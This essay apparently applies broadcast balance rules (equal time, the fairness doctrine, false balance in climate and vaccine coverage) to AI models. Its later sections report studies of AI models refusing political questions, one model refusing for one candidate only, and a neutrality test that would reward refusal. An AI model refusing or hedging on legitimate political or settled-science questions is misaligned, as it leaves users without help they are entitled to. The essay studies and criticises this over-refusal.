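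According to ABC's *Reply Comments in Support of Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026), some opponents wanted the FCC to consider the hosts' opinions, the party balance of the guests, the proportion of news to entertainment and the interviewers' credentials as journalists. Considering the first two would bring back much of the fairness doctrine through an exemption to the equal-time rule.

### Selective enforcement

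The FCC reasonably argues that the exemption had become too wide. It says section 315 exists to stop broadcasters "putting their thumbs on the scale" for a candidate. An entertainment show that regularly invited one side's candidates in order to help them win would be doing that. The FCC also points out that the rule does not forbid any interview, since a station only has to offer comparable time to rivals. And if the FCC's own staff could not say in 2003 which shows the rule still covered, the exemption had probably removed much of the rule's effect.

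The FCC's treatment of *The View* is harder to defend. A ruling that covers a show only as it was on the day of the request offers little security, because every long-running show changes its hosts and guests. In a joint comment with other civil liberties groups, The Future of Free Speech (2026) objected that the FCC had unsettled 24 years of its own guidance without fair notice. Tani (2026) reported in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show has cut back on booking candidates since February.

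The more serious charge is that the FCC is choosing its targets by their politics. Section 315 covers both radio and television, but the FCC addressed its January notice only to television. ABC argued that candidates routinely appear on talk radio without their opponents, and that the FCC had concentrated on television shows the administration saw as unfriendly. Carr explained the difference by saying that radio had no equivalent of the Leno ruling for stations to misread. NewscastStudio objected in *FCC's selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026) that the legal standard is the same in both media.

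The explanation also doesn't account for Howard Stern's radio show, which received its exemption three years before Leno's. Selective enforcement is hard to prove from one notice, and the FCC could still apply the same reading to radio. But a regulator worried about partisan interviews in general would have had little reason to exclude talk radio.

In July a post on the conservative broadcaster Sean Hannity's website, *FCC Poised to Rule ABC's "The View" Is Not a News Program*, said a decision against ABC was close. The FCC does not appear to have issued one by late November 2026, so ABC is still relying on a 2002 ruling that the FCC describes as a letter from a staff member.

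### What the November injunction decided

A court has ruled in a separate case. On 28 April, shortly after the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel told a joke that angered Trump, the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply early to renew their licences. Those renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028, according to *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026). The FCC said it gave the order because ABC had responded inadequately to an investigation of its diversity practices. ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued in August.

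On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licenses. She found that ABC was likely to show that the FCC had retaliated against it for its programming, and wrote that "this is not a close case" (Associated Press, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*, 2026). She refused to issue a broader order against any formal or informal pressure on the network's editorial decisions, because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared. The FCC said the decision was wrong on the facts and the law.

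The injunction left open whether *The View* is exempt and whether section 315 is constitutional. It is still relevant to the equal-time dispute because the same agency decides whether a show's motives are partisan and whether its owner keeps its licences. A network may give up an argument it would probably win if losing the regulator's goodwill could do it much more harm.

### Eight candidates in one answer

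The basic equal-time duty is easy to check because it relies on a list of candidates and a record of their appearances. But people still argue about who the rule covers and who is exempt. A developer that adopted a similar rule for an AI model should expect similar disputes.

Suppose a user asks a model who is running for governor in a race with two major and six minor candidates. Under an equal-words rule, a 400-word answer would give each candidate 50 words. Anyone could check compliance in seconds, but 300 words would describe people with almost no chance of winning, and the user would learn very little about the two who might win. At 50 words each, covering California's field of more than 60 candidates would take over 3,000 words.

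A rule of equal opportunity would work better. The model could name all eight candidates, identify the two front-runners and the evidence for their lead, and spend perhaps 120 words on each front-runner and 25 on each of the others. If the user then asked about one of the other six, the model would answer as readily and carefully as it would about a front-runner, within the limits of the available information. A tester could ask the same follow-up question about all eight and compare the replies.

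It is important for a model to name every candidate in its first answer. A candidate who misses out on airtime can read the station's political file and claim equal time, but candidates can't see a user's private conversation with a model. Only the user can ask for more, and people don't usually ask about someone they have never heard of.

The developer would still have to decide who counts as a major candidate, and someone just below the line would object, much as Lar Daly did. The developer could publish a polling threshold before the campaign and apply it to every party. This would be imperfect, since polls can be scarce and coverage affects their results, but it would be safer than letting the model or its developer judge who is a serious candidate. Outsiders could check whether the developer had followed the threshold without guessing at anyone's motives.

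Equal opportunity in broadcasting also relies on candidates speaking for themselves. A station that gives candidates airtime and cannot edit what they say has little chance to slant it, but an AI model writes every description itself. It could write 120 words on one candidate's policies and 120 words on another's scandals, and comparing word counts would not reveal the slant.

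## Whether balance duties make speakers say less

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because speaking would burden them or expose them to punishment. When the Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969, it thought the danger of the doctrine chilling broadcasters' speech was speculative. By 1985 the FCC was convinced the danger was real. AI developers have a similar temptation, since a company that fears accusations of bias can have its model decline to answer.

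### Why silence was cheap

The fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial public issues and to air opposing views on the issues they covered, so in principle a station could not comply by staying silent. But the FCC admitted in its 1985 report that it had enforced these two duties very unevenly. It presumed that stations covered enough controversial issues, and it ruled only once, in 1976, that a station had wrongly ignored one. Nearly all its orders concerned stations' failure to air opposing views, which they had to do even on issues they could have safely ignored. The safest policy was therefore to cover just enough controversy to satisfy the first duty.

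Suppose a small station has a spare half-hour. A music programme would make a profit of $300, and a talk by a campaigner against rent control would make $400, so without a balance duty the station broadcasts the talk. Now suppose that under a balance duty, broadcasting the talk brings an even chance of having to give supporters of rent control a free half-hour, which would displace another music programme. The expected cost is half of $300, or $150, which cuts the expected profit from the talk to $250. That is less than the $300 from music, so the station plays music instead.

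Legal bills added to the risk of airing controversy. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, spent at least $20,000 on lawyers before the FCC cleared it of unbalanced coverage, and its executives and news staff spent 481 hours on the case. Spokane's three television stations together made about $494,000 in profit in 1972. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20,000 bill would add only $20 to the expected cost of airing a controversial talk, and the real chance was probably lower, given how few complaints the FCC pursued. But a small station could reasonably worry about a bill it couldn't pay.

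The station in the example could instead invite a supporter of rent control onto the same programme. If that cost $50, the profit would be $350, and a debate would earn more than music. A balance duty therefore discourages one-sided talks, editorials and advertisements much more than it discourages debates.

The FCC could also have penalised stations for ignoring the issue. A $100 penalty would cut the profit from music to $200, making even the one-sided talk the better choice. The FCC rejected stricter enforcement of the duty to cover issues because it would have interfered more with editors and given officials more opportunities to abuse their power.

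### What broadcasters told the FCC

Most of the evidence in the 1985 report came from broadcasters describing their own caution. The CBS anchor Dan Rather recalled working at a Houston radio station where journalists discussed what the FCC might think of a story, while journalists at the newspaper that owned the station did not worry about it. A radio station in southern California abandoned a series on religious cults because of what it might cost to defend. Another Houston station interviewed a former city official about police pay and cut his remarks about firefighters' pay, fearing they would create new obligations. In a 1982 survey by the National Association of Broadcasters, only 45 percent of responding stations had aired an editorial in the previous two years.

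The doctrine's defenders called this testimony self-serving and thin. The association had supplied 45 examples, some of them anonymous. The FCC replied that broadcasters who admitted to timidity risked their reputations and might get into trouble with the regulator. This reply is not very convincing, because broadcasters who wanted the doctrine abolished had a lot to gain from describing its harms, and by 1985 the FCC was on their side. In 1974 it had heard similar claims and found "no credible evidence" that its policies reduced coverage overall. The survey also has no comparison group, and some stations may have avoided editorials for another reason, such as not wanting to annoy advertisers.

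Supporters of the doctrine supplied better evidence. The Public Media Center, which helped campaign groups get airtime, described a coalition that wanted a deposit on drinks containers in California. When the industry began advertising against the measure, the coalition wrote to all 500 stations in the state. It asked for two free advertisements for each one the industry bought, and suggested that stations could avoid giving free time by refusing to sell the industry any. Fewer than a third of them sold the industry time. The center may have exaggerated its success, but the National Rifle Association and a glass-packaging trade group, which also wanted to keep the doctrine, both complained that stations refused their advertisements to avoid giving free replies.

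These cases all involve advertisements, which are one-sided by design, and the rent-control example predicts the strongest effect there. The evidence that the doctrine suppressed ordinary journalism is weaker, though it includes the case of WXUR, a religious station serving Philadelphia that lost its licence in the early 1970s partly for fairness violations. The FCC's own hearing examiner had found it "almost inconceivable" that any station could have aired more varied opinions, yet WXUR was at much greater risk under the doctrine than a station that played only records would have been.

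### Complaints as a political weapon

Officials also used the doctrine to silence critics. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, describe how the Kennedy White House secretly organised a citizens' committee in 1963 to defend a treaty banning nuclear tests. The committee demanded reply time from stations whose hosts attacked the treaty, and it threatened to complain to the FCC.

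The Democratic National Committee used the same tactic in the 1964 election, when it monitored conservative radio and handed out kits explaining how to demand airtime. *"Chilling" the Internet?* (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998) reports that the campaign sent stations 1,035 letters and won 1,678 hours of free time. Samples and Matzko instead count about 1,700 free broadcasts, which seems more plausible because the programmes that provoked these demands could be as short as 15 minutes. Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

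The Red Lion case came out of this campaign, although the Supreme Court did not know it. The Democratic committee had ordered 50,000 copies of Fred Cook's book in advance to get it published. The committee, not Cook, heard Billy James Hargis attack him on the radio, and it helped Cook file his complaints. Most of the stations that carried Hargis dropped him, even though the station in Red Lion charged only $7.50 for a quarter-hour. The trouble of dealing with complaints probably deterred them more than the value of the airtime they would have had to give up for replies. They may have had other reasons too, since the Kennedy administration singled out conservative broadcasters for tax audits.

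The Nixon administration concentrated on the television networks. White House aide Charles Colson visited all three in September 1970 and then telephoned the chairman or president of CBS about once a month. Colson's colleague Jeb Magruder proposed monitoring broadcasts and making official complaints through the FCC. In 1973, CBS stopped airing instant analysis of presidential statements after its chairman met with Nixon's chief of staff. The chairman denied giving in to pressure, but CBS brought the analysis back after a memo about the meeting leaked.

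Officials in both parties expected the fairness doctrine to intimidate broadcasters, and it sometimes did. Its effect is harder to separate from that of the FCC's power over licences. Some of the doctrine's defenders argued in 1985 that officials could always use licence renewals or tax audits instead, and the FCC answered that this was no reason to let them keep the doctrine as well. Both sides had a point, and officials do still have other tools. In 2026, decades after the doctrine ended, the FCC found ways to put pressure on ABC.

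### Radio before and after repeal

Testimony can show that some stations held back, but not whether listeners heard less overall. Hazlett and Sosa tried to measure the overall effect with industry data in 1997, and presented the figures again in 1998. They used a trade yearbook that listed the formats of American radio stations from 1975 to 1995, counting any format that a station broadcast for more than 20 hours a week. They grouped the formats into music, information (news, talk and public affairs), religious, foreign-language or ethnic, and mixed.

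On AM radio, information formats rose from 4.29 percent of all formats in 1975 to 27.60 percent in 1995. Nearly all the growth came after repeal. The share rose about 2.4 percentage points in the 12 years to 1987 and 20.89 points in the next eight. On FM, it rose only from 4.64 to 7.39 percent over the same 20 years.

In 1981, before it ended the fairness doctrine, the FCC dropped guidelines that AM stations should devote 8 percent of their programming, and FM stations 6 percent, to something other than entertainment. Hazlett and Sosa found that this change had little effect on the supply of information. They concluded that the fairness doctrine had discouraged controversial speech, and that stations broadcast more of it after the doctrine ended.

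The main rival explanation is that music moved to FM. FM sounds better, which matters more for music than for conversation, and it overtook AM in listening in 1979. AM stations therefore needed something else to broadcast, regardless of what the FCC did. But this can't easily explain the timing, since AM stations had been losing listeners for years before talk radio became popular. The FM figures also count against Hazlett and Sosa's explanation, because repeal freed FM stations just as much and most of them kept playing music. The most likely explanation is that competition from FM gave AM stations a reason to change, and repeal made talk a less risky choice.

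Satellite distribution is another possible explanation, because it let one host reach stations across the country at little cost to each. An article reprinted by Macmillan recounts that Rush Limbaugh's show went national soon after repeal. The effects of repeal and national syndication are therefore very hard to separate, and a study of a single country with one repeal date has no comparison group that could separate them.

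Deregulation after 1995 cannot explain the rise that Hazlett and Sosa measured, because their data end that year. According to Little Green Footballs' *Sounds about right*, the political scientists Jeffrey Berry and Sarah Sobieraj attribute the success of talk radio to the decline of music stations and to deregulation, including a 1996 law that relaxed limits on ownership. That law may well have helped talk radio keep growing afterwards.

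A bigger problem is that more talk programming doesn't necessarily bring a wider range of views. A yearbook entry that lists a station as "talk" does not show whether it broadcasts debates or one host's opinions all day. Halpin, Heidbreder and colleagues (2007), in *The Structural Imbalance of Political Talk Radio*, counted the hours of political talk on 257 news and talk stations belonging to the five largest commercial owners. Conservative programmes made up 91 percent of weekday political talk, and 236 of the stations broadcast no progressive talk. In the ten largest radio markets, where they counted every news and talk station, the conservative share was 76 percent.

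The Center for American Progress and Free Press published the report while campaigning for tighter ownership rules, and they blamed consolidation and syndication more than repeal. The report has no comparable count from before 1987, so it can't show that diversity fell. But the fairness doctrine was supposed to give listeners contrasting views as well as more coverage, and Hazlett and Sosa measured only the amount. Their study is good evidence that the doctrine held back talk on AM radio, though it doesn't show whether the typical listener heard a wider range of opinion after repeal.

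### The fall in bookings on "The View"

The equal-time rule creates a similar incentive today, because one interview can give every rival a claim to airtime. The Future of Free Speech and the groups that joined its comment predicted that broadcasters who owed time to dozens of candidates would book none. On 5 July 2026, Tani reported that *The View* had not featured any candidate in a competitive midterm race since the FCC's inquiry became public in February. Senator Cory Booker appeared in March while up for re-election, but he had no primary challenger.

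The show also turned down two candidates for Congress, Darializa Avila Chevalier and Claire Valdez, when a representative of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, proposed booking them alongside him. A person familiar with the discussions told Tani that the show's staff gave several reasons, including caution about candidates while the inquiry continued. A network source said that the show prefers celebrities and national figures, and would rarely book several local politicians who had never held office. That explanation is plausible for these two candidates but does not explain why no others appeared. The show had interviewed both Mamdani and Andrew Cuomo during the 2025 race for mayor.

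The staff's remark is unusually direct evidence that balance duties can still make broadcasters say less, but one programme cannot show how large the effect is across television. Tani did not compare the period with the same months of an earlier midterm year, when the show might also have had few candidates. Shepardson (2026) reported in *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting 'The View'* that ABC urged the FCC not to apply the rule to the show two days after Tani's report, and a lack of candidate guests helps ABC's argument. Still, the FCC had not ruled against the show or fined anyone, so the inquiry alone seems to have been enough to make the show's staff cautious.

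### When AI models decline to answer

An AI model can avoid a political question by refusing it, answering a safer one, or saying that opinions differ without explaining what they are. The main burden of balance for a radio station, lost airtime, hardly applies to a model, which can write the opposing case in seconds. But its developer still risks more from a slanted answer, which can become a news story, than from a bland one, which usually just disappoints the person who asked.

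Leading models now refuse fairly rarely. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested several of them on requests from opposing political sides. It scored even-handedness, meaning equal quality, effort and willingness to engage for both sides' requests, and counted refusals separately. It also recorded how often a model added caveats or counterarguments when the user had asked for one side.

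| Model | Refusals | Even-handedness | Volunteered opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 90% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 90% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 82% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 91% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 53% | 30% |

Grok refused most often and was also the least even-handed, so refusing did not make it fair. The researchers then trained their own model to treat the two sides consistently. Its even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 percent, while its refusals fell from 4 percent to zero. Developers apparently don't have to choose between fairness and answering. The figures for opposing views are a poor measure of empty hedging, because a substantive counterargument can be useful.

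Refusals are more common in some other settings. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added a short biography of the user to political prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of them at the first attempt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4 percent and GPT-6 Luna 2.4 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model from Meta, refused 29.7 percent. For the two Llama models with notable refusal rates, the rate for the same questions varied by 8 to 17 percentage points depending on the user's stated ideology or race.

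*Poli-Bias* (2026) used paired prompts about international conflicts and counted how often a model refused only one version of a pair. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B refused similar shares of prompts, 21.1 and 22.2 percent. But GPT-OSS refused just one version in 3.8 percent of pairs, while Qwen did so in 18.0 percent. Qwen's pattern is worse because it more often helps one user and turns away another who makes the matching request.

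Refusal rates also depend on what the tester asks for. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) told models to choose one of two positions. Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced, refused in 37.8 percent of cases on legal abortion, 68.9 percent on sanctuary cities and 83.3 percent on gun control. The rate fell sharply when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. These numbers are not comparable with the 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, because a model that won't pick a side on gun control may still explain the dispute well.

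Some models also restrict what they say about elections. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably voters in the 2024 US presidential election would view the candidates. Some declined, often saying that they could not forecast an election or did not want to influence voters. Claude 3 Haiku, another old model, refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. The difference may have been an accident of wording, but refusing for only one candidate is unfair even if it is accidental.

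### Why a neutrality test can reward refusal

A poorly designed test can encourage developers to make their models refuse requests. Suppose a tester sends two models 100 pairs of matching requests, with each pair containing one from the left and one from the right. Model A answers everything and treats both sides equally well in 90 pairs. Model B refuses both requests in the 40 hardest pairs and treats both sides equally well in 57 of the other 60.

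If the tester leaves out the refusals, B scores 95 percent and A scores 90. If the tester counts two refusals as equal treatment, B scores 97 percent, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Yet A gave fair help in 90 pairs and B in only 57. Training a model to maximise either score would teach it to avoid hard questions. The FCC made much the same mistake when it penalised stations for unbalanced coverage but almost never for failing to cover an issue.

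Counting fair and useful answers as a share of all 100 pairs would fix this, since A would score 90 and B 57. The tester would have to check that each answer is useful as well as that the model was willing to give one. Otherwise, a model could score just as well by replacing its refusals with empty hedging.

Some refusals are still reasonable. If a user asks whom to vote for, a model can decline to recommend anyone and explain how the candidates differ on the issues the user cares about. If it has no recent polling, it can decline to give a precise election forecast and give the results of the latest polls it knows of. It should refuse to invent a damaging quotation from a real candidate. In each case, the model should treat equivalent requests the same way regardless of party, briefly explain why it is declining, and offer whatever help it properly can.

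A refusal is much harder to defend when the question is settled. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism and the model says only that the subject is controversial, the developer may avoid a complaint, but the parent doesn't learn that researchers have looked for a link many times and found none.

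## What happens when settled science is reported as a two-sided debate

American newspapers never had a legal duty to air opposing views, but for years many of their reporters did so anyway. Their stories on climate change often set the findings of a large scientific field beside the objections of a few critics, without saying how many experts held each view. Researchers have counted how often this happened and tested its effect on readers in experiments. Their results are useful to AI developers because a model can also mislead people about a settled question without saying anything false.

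### Climate coverage in four American newspapers

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied four leading newspapers: the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the Washington Post and the New York Times. A search for "global warming" found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002, excluding opinion pieces. Boykoff and Boykoff sampled every sixth story, 636 in all, of which 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

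| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Gave only the case that humans contribute | 5.88% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised that humans contribute | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Gave both sides but emphasised doubt | 6.18% |

The second side in these stories was the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the rise in temperature. In 1995, for example, the Washington Post quoted a weather forecaster who expected that by 2000 people would regard the man-made greenhouse theory as "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century."

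In 1988 and 1989, the great majority of stories emphasised the human contribution, as scientists did. Balanced stories became common in 1990, and every year from then until 2002, newspaper coverage differed significantly from the scientific reports. Coverage moved away from the scientists' view as scientists grew more confident in it.

Some of the early stories deserve less criticism. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN-sponsored body that assesses climate research, first reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate in the mid-1990s. A reporter who called the cause uncertain in 1991 was closer to the evidence than one who did so in 2001.

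Boykoff and Boykoff also examined 367 stories about what to do about climate change. They coded 78.20 percent as balanced between cautious or voluntary measures and urgent or mandatory ones, and called this biased too, because scientists broadly agreed that governments should act immediately. *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, objected that this confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The objection is right, because whether to make emission cuts mandatory depends partly on costs and values, so reporters had good reason to present several positions. The 78.20 percent figure is therefore mostly not evidence of false balance, unlike the 52.65 percent figure.

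### How far the pattern has faded

Maxwell Boykoff later helped to repeat the count in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), which sampled 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that conveyed some view of what causes climate change, about 90 percent represented the science accurately, 150 (5.6 percent) gave a false balance, and 113 denied or played down the human role.

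Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82 percent, just after hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. It was highest in 2015, at 96 percent. Three conservative newspapers were the least accurate over the whole period: Canada's National Post, Australia's Daily Telegraph and Britain's Daily Mail, including the Sunday editions of the last two. Each was accurate in 71 to 73 percent of its articles, although the samples were small and the differences only weakly significant. The main problem at the Mail and the National Post was one-sided doubt, which a balance rule might even have reduced. Their articles that dismissed the human role in climate change outnumbered balanced ones by about two to one.

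The two counts are not strictly comparable. The later one left out the Wall Street Journal and the Los Angeles Times, included letters and editorials, and treated an article as accurate if it took human-caused warming for granted, as a report on a Senate climate bill did. But false balance fell to 6.9 percent of articles in the New York Times and 3.9 percent in the Washington Post, and these differences can hardly explain such a large drop. McAllister and colleagues complained that other researchers were still citing the 2004 figures as if they described current coverage.

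According to research that McAllister and colleagues summarise, journalists still quote contrarians but now more often explain in the same article why their claims are wrong.

The sociologist Rachel Wetts found that major newspapers were about twice as likely to cover press releases opposing climate action as those supporting it. She saw no sign that this had declined since the mid-2000s, according to DeSmog's *Mainstream News Prioritises Big Business and Opponents of Climate Action* (2020). Courthouse News reported that newspapers picked up about 16 percent of releases from business groups and 2.9 percent of those from scientific and technical organisations. Wetts regarded this as continuing false balance, but the figures more precisely measure who gets heard in arguments about policy. A newspaper could quote far too many trade associations without ever suggesting that the cause of warming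 was in doubt.

More recent evidence suggests that the argument has moved from the science to the policy. *The Media Is Complicit in the Climate Confusion* (Westervelt, 2025) describes a research review, co-written by Boykoff, which found that the pairing of scientific statements with contrarian ones had tapered off, but that news media, especially the business press, still gave fossil fuel companies a platform. *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025* (Brooker, 2026) reports that nearly 100 editorials opposed further climate action that year, more than double the number that supported it. The opposing editorials criticised policies without denying climate change. Such editorials are not false balance, because editorials are supposed to take sides and climate policy is contested.

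Television and radio may lag behind newspapers. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, monitored news programmes on 18 French channels throughout 2025 and detected an average of 13 cases of climate misinformation a week. It counted false and misleading claims, so its figure does not measure how often broadcasters presented settled science as a debate.

### Why reporters balanced

Most reporters who wrote balanced climate stories were following a rule that works well in politics. If two parties disagree about a tax, a fair reporter presents the best case for each. Boykoff and Boykoff argue that reporters applied this rule to a scientific question, where the two sides did not have comparable evidence.

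Balance also saved time. Few reporters could evaluate a climate model before a deadline, and even specialist science writers often lacked the expertise. A reporter who couldn't tell which scientist was right could avoid being wrong by quoting both. Communication researchers quoted by Boykoff and Boykoff called balance "a surrogate for validity checks".

Lobbyists took advantage of two-sided reporting, which let them cast doubt on climate science without persuading most scientists or even most reporters. In 1998 someone leaked a plan drafted by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups, who had met at the American Petroleum Institute's office in Washington. They proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. They would judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that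 raised questions about climate science.

A balance norm helps lobbyists most when the evidence is most heavily against them. An extra spokesperson for one side adds little to its coverage when experts are evenly divided, but when 97 of 100 experts agree, the norm can give the other three half of the coverage.

AI developers have less excuse for false balance than a reporter on a deadline, since they train their models on far more climate research than any reporter could read. But they may fear accusations of bias as much as editors do, and that fear was part of why editors found balance attractive.

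### What readers conclude about the experts

Perceived consensus is the share of experts who a reader believes agree on a claim. Most people cannot check climate data or vaccine trials themselves, so they rely heavily on their impression of what experts think.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four news articles. One made claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one only against, one only for, and one was about something else. Those who read the balanced article were more likely to think that experts were divided. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. A few years later, researchers planning a similar experiment expected an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary, based on earlier literature.

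Readers do not seem to discount a contrarian who lacks expertise. Imundo and the Northwestern University psychologist David Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change, in which contrarian views lowered perceived consensus even when they appeared beside the mainstream view, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. SESP Magazine (2022), which Northwestern publishes, compares this to a television interviewer who makes doctors look evenly split by inviting one supporter and one opponent of masks.

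Not every experiment has found such an effect. In two earlier studies, false balance changed readers' impressions in some versions but not others, and on one topic conflicting articles made people less uncertain. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion*, reviews this work and points out that it shares a weakness with Dixon and Clarke's, which is that participants had only the article to go on. A reader who sees one expert quoted on each side, and nothing else, could reasonably conclude that experts disagree.

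### Whether readers correct for balance

In one experiment, Koehler had 393 Americans each read one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had judged. Everyone saw the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some participants also saw two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, and were told that the comments came from opposite sides.

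The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For instance, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2 percent disagreed. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38 percent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed.

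A balanced pair of economists can be misleading. If someone picks two economists at random, the chance of getting one on each side is just under 4 percent for the carbon tax statement (2 × 0.93 × 0.02) and about 27 percent for the minimum wage (2 × 0.38 × 0.36). The balanced version showed such a pair every time. Participants already knew the true split, so they should have ignored the pair when judging how far the economists agreed.

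On the two statements with strong agreement, people who saw comments as well as percentages perceived less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. The comments made little difference on the two divided statements. People who saw the comments were also less likely to think that the economists agreed strongly enough to guide government policy. The effect was modest, as the comments' blurring of the difference between agreed and divided statements explained about 3 percent of the variation in judgments of agreement.

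More encouragingly, the comments had no statistically significant effect when Koehler asked people to predict how many of 20 further economists would agree. People may have paid more attention to the percentages when the question was about a specific number.

Koehler used film reviews in three other experiments with a total of 740 people. Everyone saw how many critics had liked or disliked each film, and some also saw an excerpt from the best review and another from the worst. The excerpts made people slightly worse at telling acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. In the first experiment, people who saw the excerpts estimated the acclaimed films' scores at 88.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 90.0 for those who did not. Readers therefore corrected for most, but not all, of the imbalance.

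The effect was largest in the experiment that made people read each excerpt carefully by asking them to rate it. This is worrying because real news articles tend to feature lively quotations and mention the state of the evidence in passing.

One likely explanation is that people are bad at allowing for how someone chose an example. Koehler cites an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a cruel prison guard. Even those who knew the guard was unusually cruel tended to think worse of guards in general. Two opposing comments may also suggest a fifty-fifty split, or any visible conflict may make people less sure. Koehler's experiments could not separate these explanations.

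A model would create the same problem if it wrote that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming and then gave each side a paragraph. The percentage would be correct, but users would still conclude that scientists disagree more than they do.

### From perceived consensus to belief and intention

Readers can misjudge what experts think without changing their own minds. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) measured both readers' perception of expert opinion and their own views in an experiment with 714 Americans. Four of the five groups read a mock news article in which some scientists presented evidence that humans are warming the planet and others rejected it. Three of those groups first read a warning about false balance, a statement that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, or both.

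| What people read | Perceived consensus | Acceptance of human-caused warming | Support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Balanced article only | 63.5% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| Consensus statement, then article | 86.1% | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Both, then article | 83.9% | 3.53 | 3.61 |

The balanced article alone lowered perceived consensus by 5.4 percentage points (about a quarter of a standard deviation). Acceptance of human-caused warming fell by about a sixth of a standard deviation, and support for climate policy barely changed. Neither change was statistically significant, but groups of about 145 people are too small to detect such slight changes reliably, so false balance may still have affected belief. Cook and colleagues cite another experiment in which false balance reduced both acceptance of climate change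 and support for cutting emissions.

People who read no article underestimated the consensus by nearly 30 points. The balanced article added only about 5 points to that error. Years of earlier coverage may have contributed to the initial error, but an experiment with one article cannot measure how much.

Belief about vaccines seems easier to shift. Dixon and Clarke's balanced article left readers less certain that vaccines do not cause autism. *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013) describes a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, who also became less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children. The question was hypothetical for these students, so it is hard to know what they would do as parents.

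Politics may explain the difference. In the climate experiment, people's support for free markets predicted their acceptance of human-caused warming far better than anything they read. Someone whose view of climate change follows from their politics has less reason to revise it after one article, whereas many of the students had probably never thought much about vaccine safety.

In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) invented a disease called dysomeria so that participants would have no existing opinions about it. In three experiments, 887 people, mostly students at German universities, learned that health authorities recommended a vaccine against the disease and then watched a mock television debate. In every experiment, a guest who opposed the vaccine lowered participants' opinion of vaccination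 and their intention to get vaccinated. Their confidence in the vaccine's safety and effectiveness also fell in the two experiments that measured it.

Everyone in these experiments heard the opponent, so the results show the harm done by a misleading speaker more than by balance itself. They are mainly useful for comparing ways to limit that harm.

### Which remedies worked

Communication researchers usually recommend that journalists report the weight of evidence, that is, say where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. This produced by far the biggest change in Cook and colleagues' experiment. People who read about the 97 percent agreement before the balanced article put the consensus at 86.1 percent, against 63.5 percent for those who read only the article. Part of that gain came simply from having just read the answer. The overall test of whether reading about the agreement also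 changed acceptance of human-caused warming fell just short of statistical significance.

A consensus statement can also help when it comes after the false balance. In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, a statement about the broader agreement among experts reduced the weight readers gave to climate change deniers, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports an experiment in which such statements reduced belief in a link between vaccines and autism by roughly half a standard deviation, though participants did not have to weigh them against an opposing expert.

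These findings are compatible with Koehler's. Cook and colleagues compared people who knew how expert opinion was truly split with people who did not, and knowing it helped a great deal. All of Koehler's participants knew the split, but reading a balanced pair of comments reduced the benefit. Journalists and models should therefore state the weight of evidence and avoid presenting the rest of the answer as an even debate.

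Outnumbering the dissenter did not reduce the dissenter's influence on viewers. Schmid and colleagues showed some viewers a debate with three guests on each side and others a debate with five supporters of the vaccine and one opponent. In the first experiment, the larger group of supporters seemed to help a little when one of them answered the opponent. The two bigger experiments found no benefit, even among viewers who correctly remembered how many guests had been on each side.

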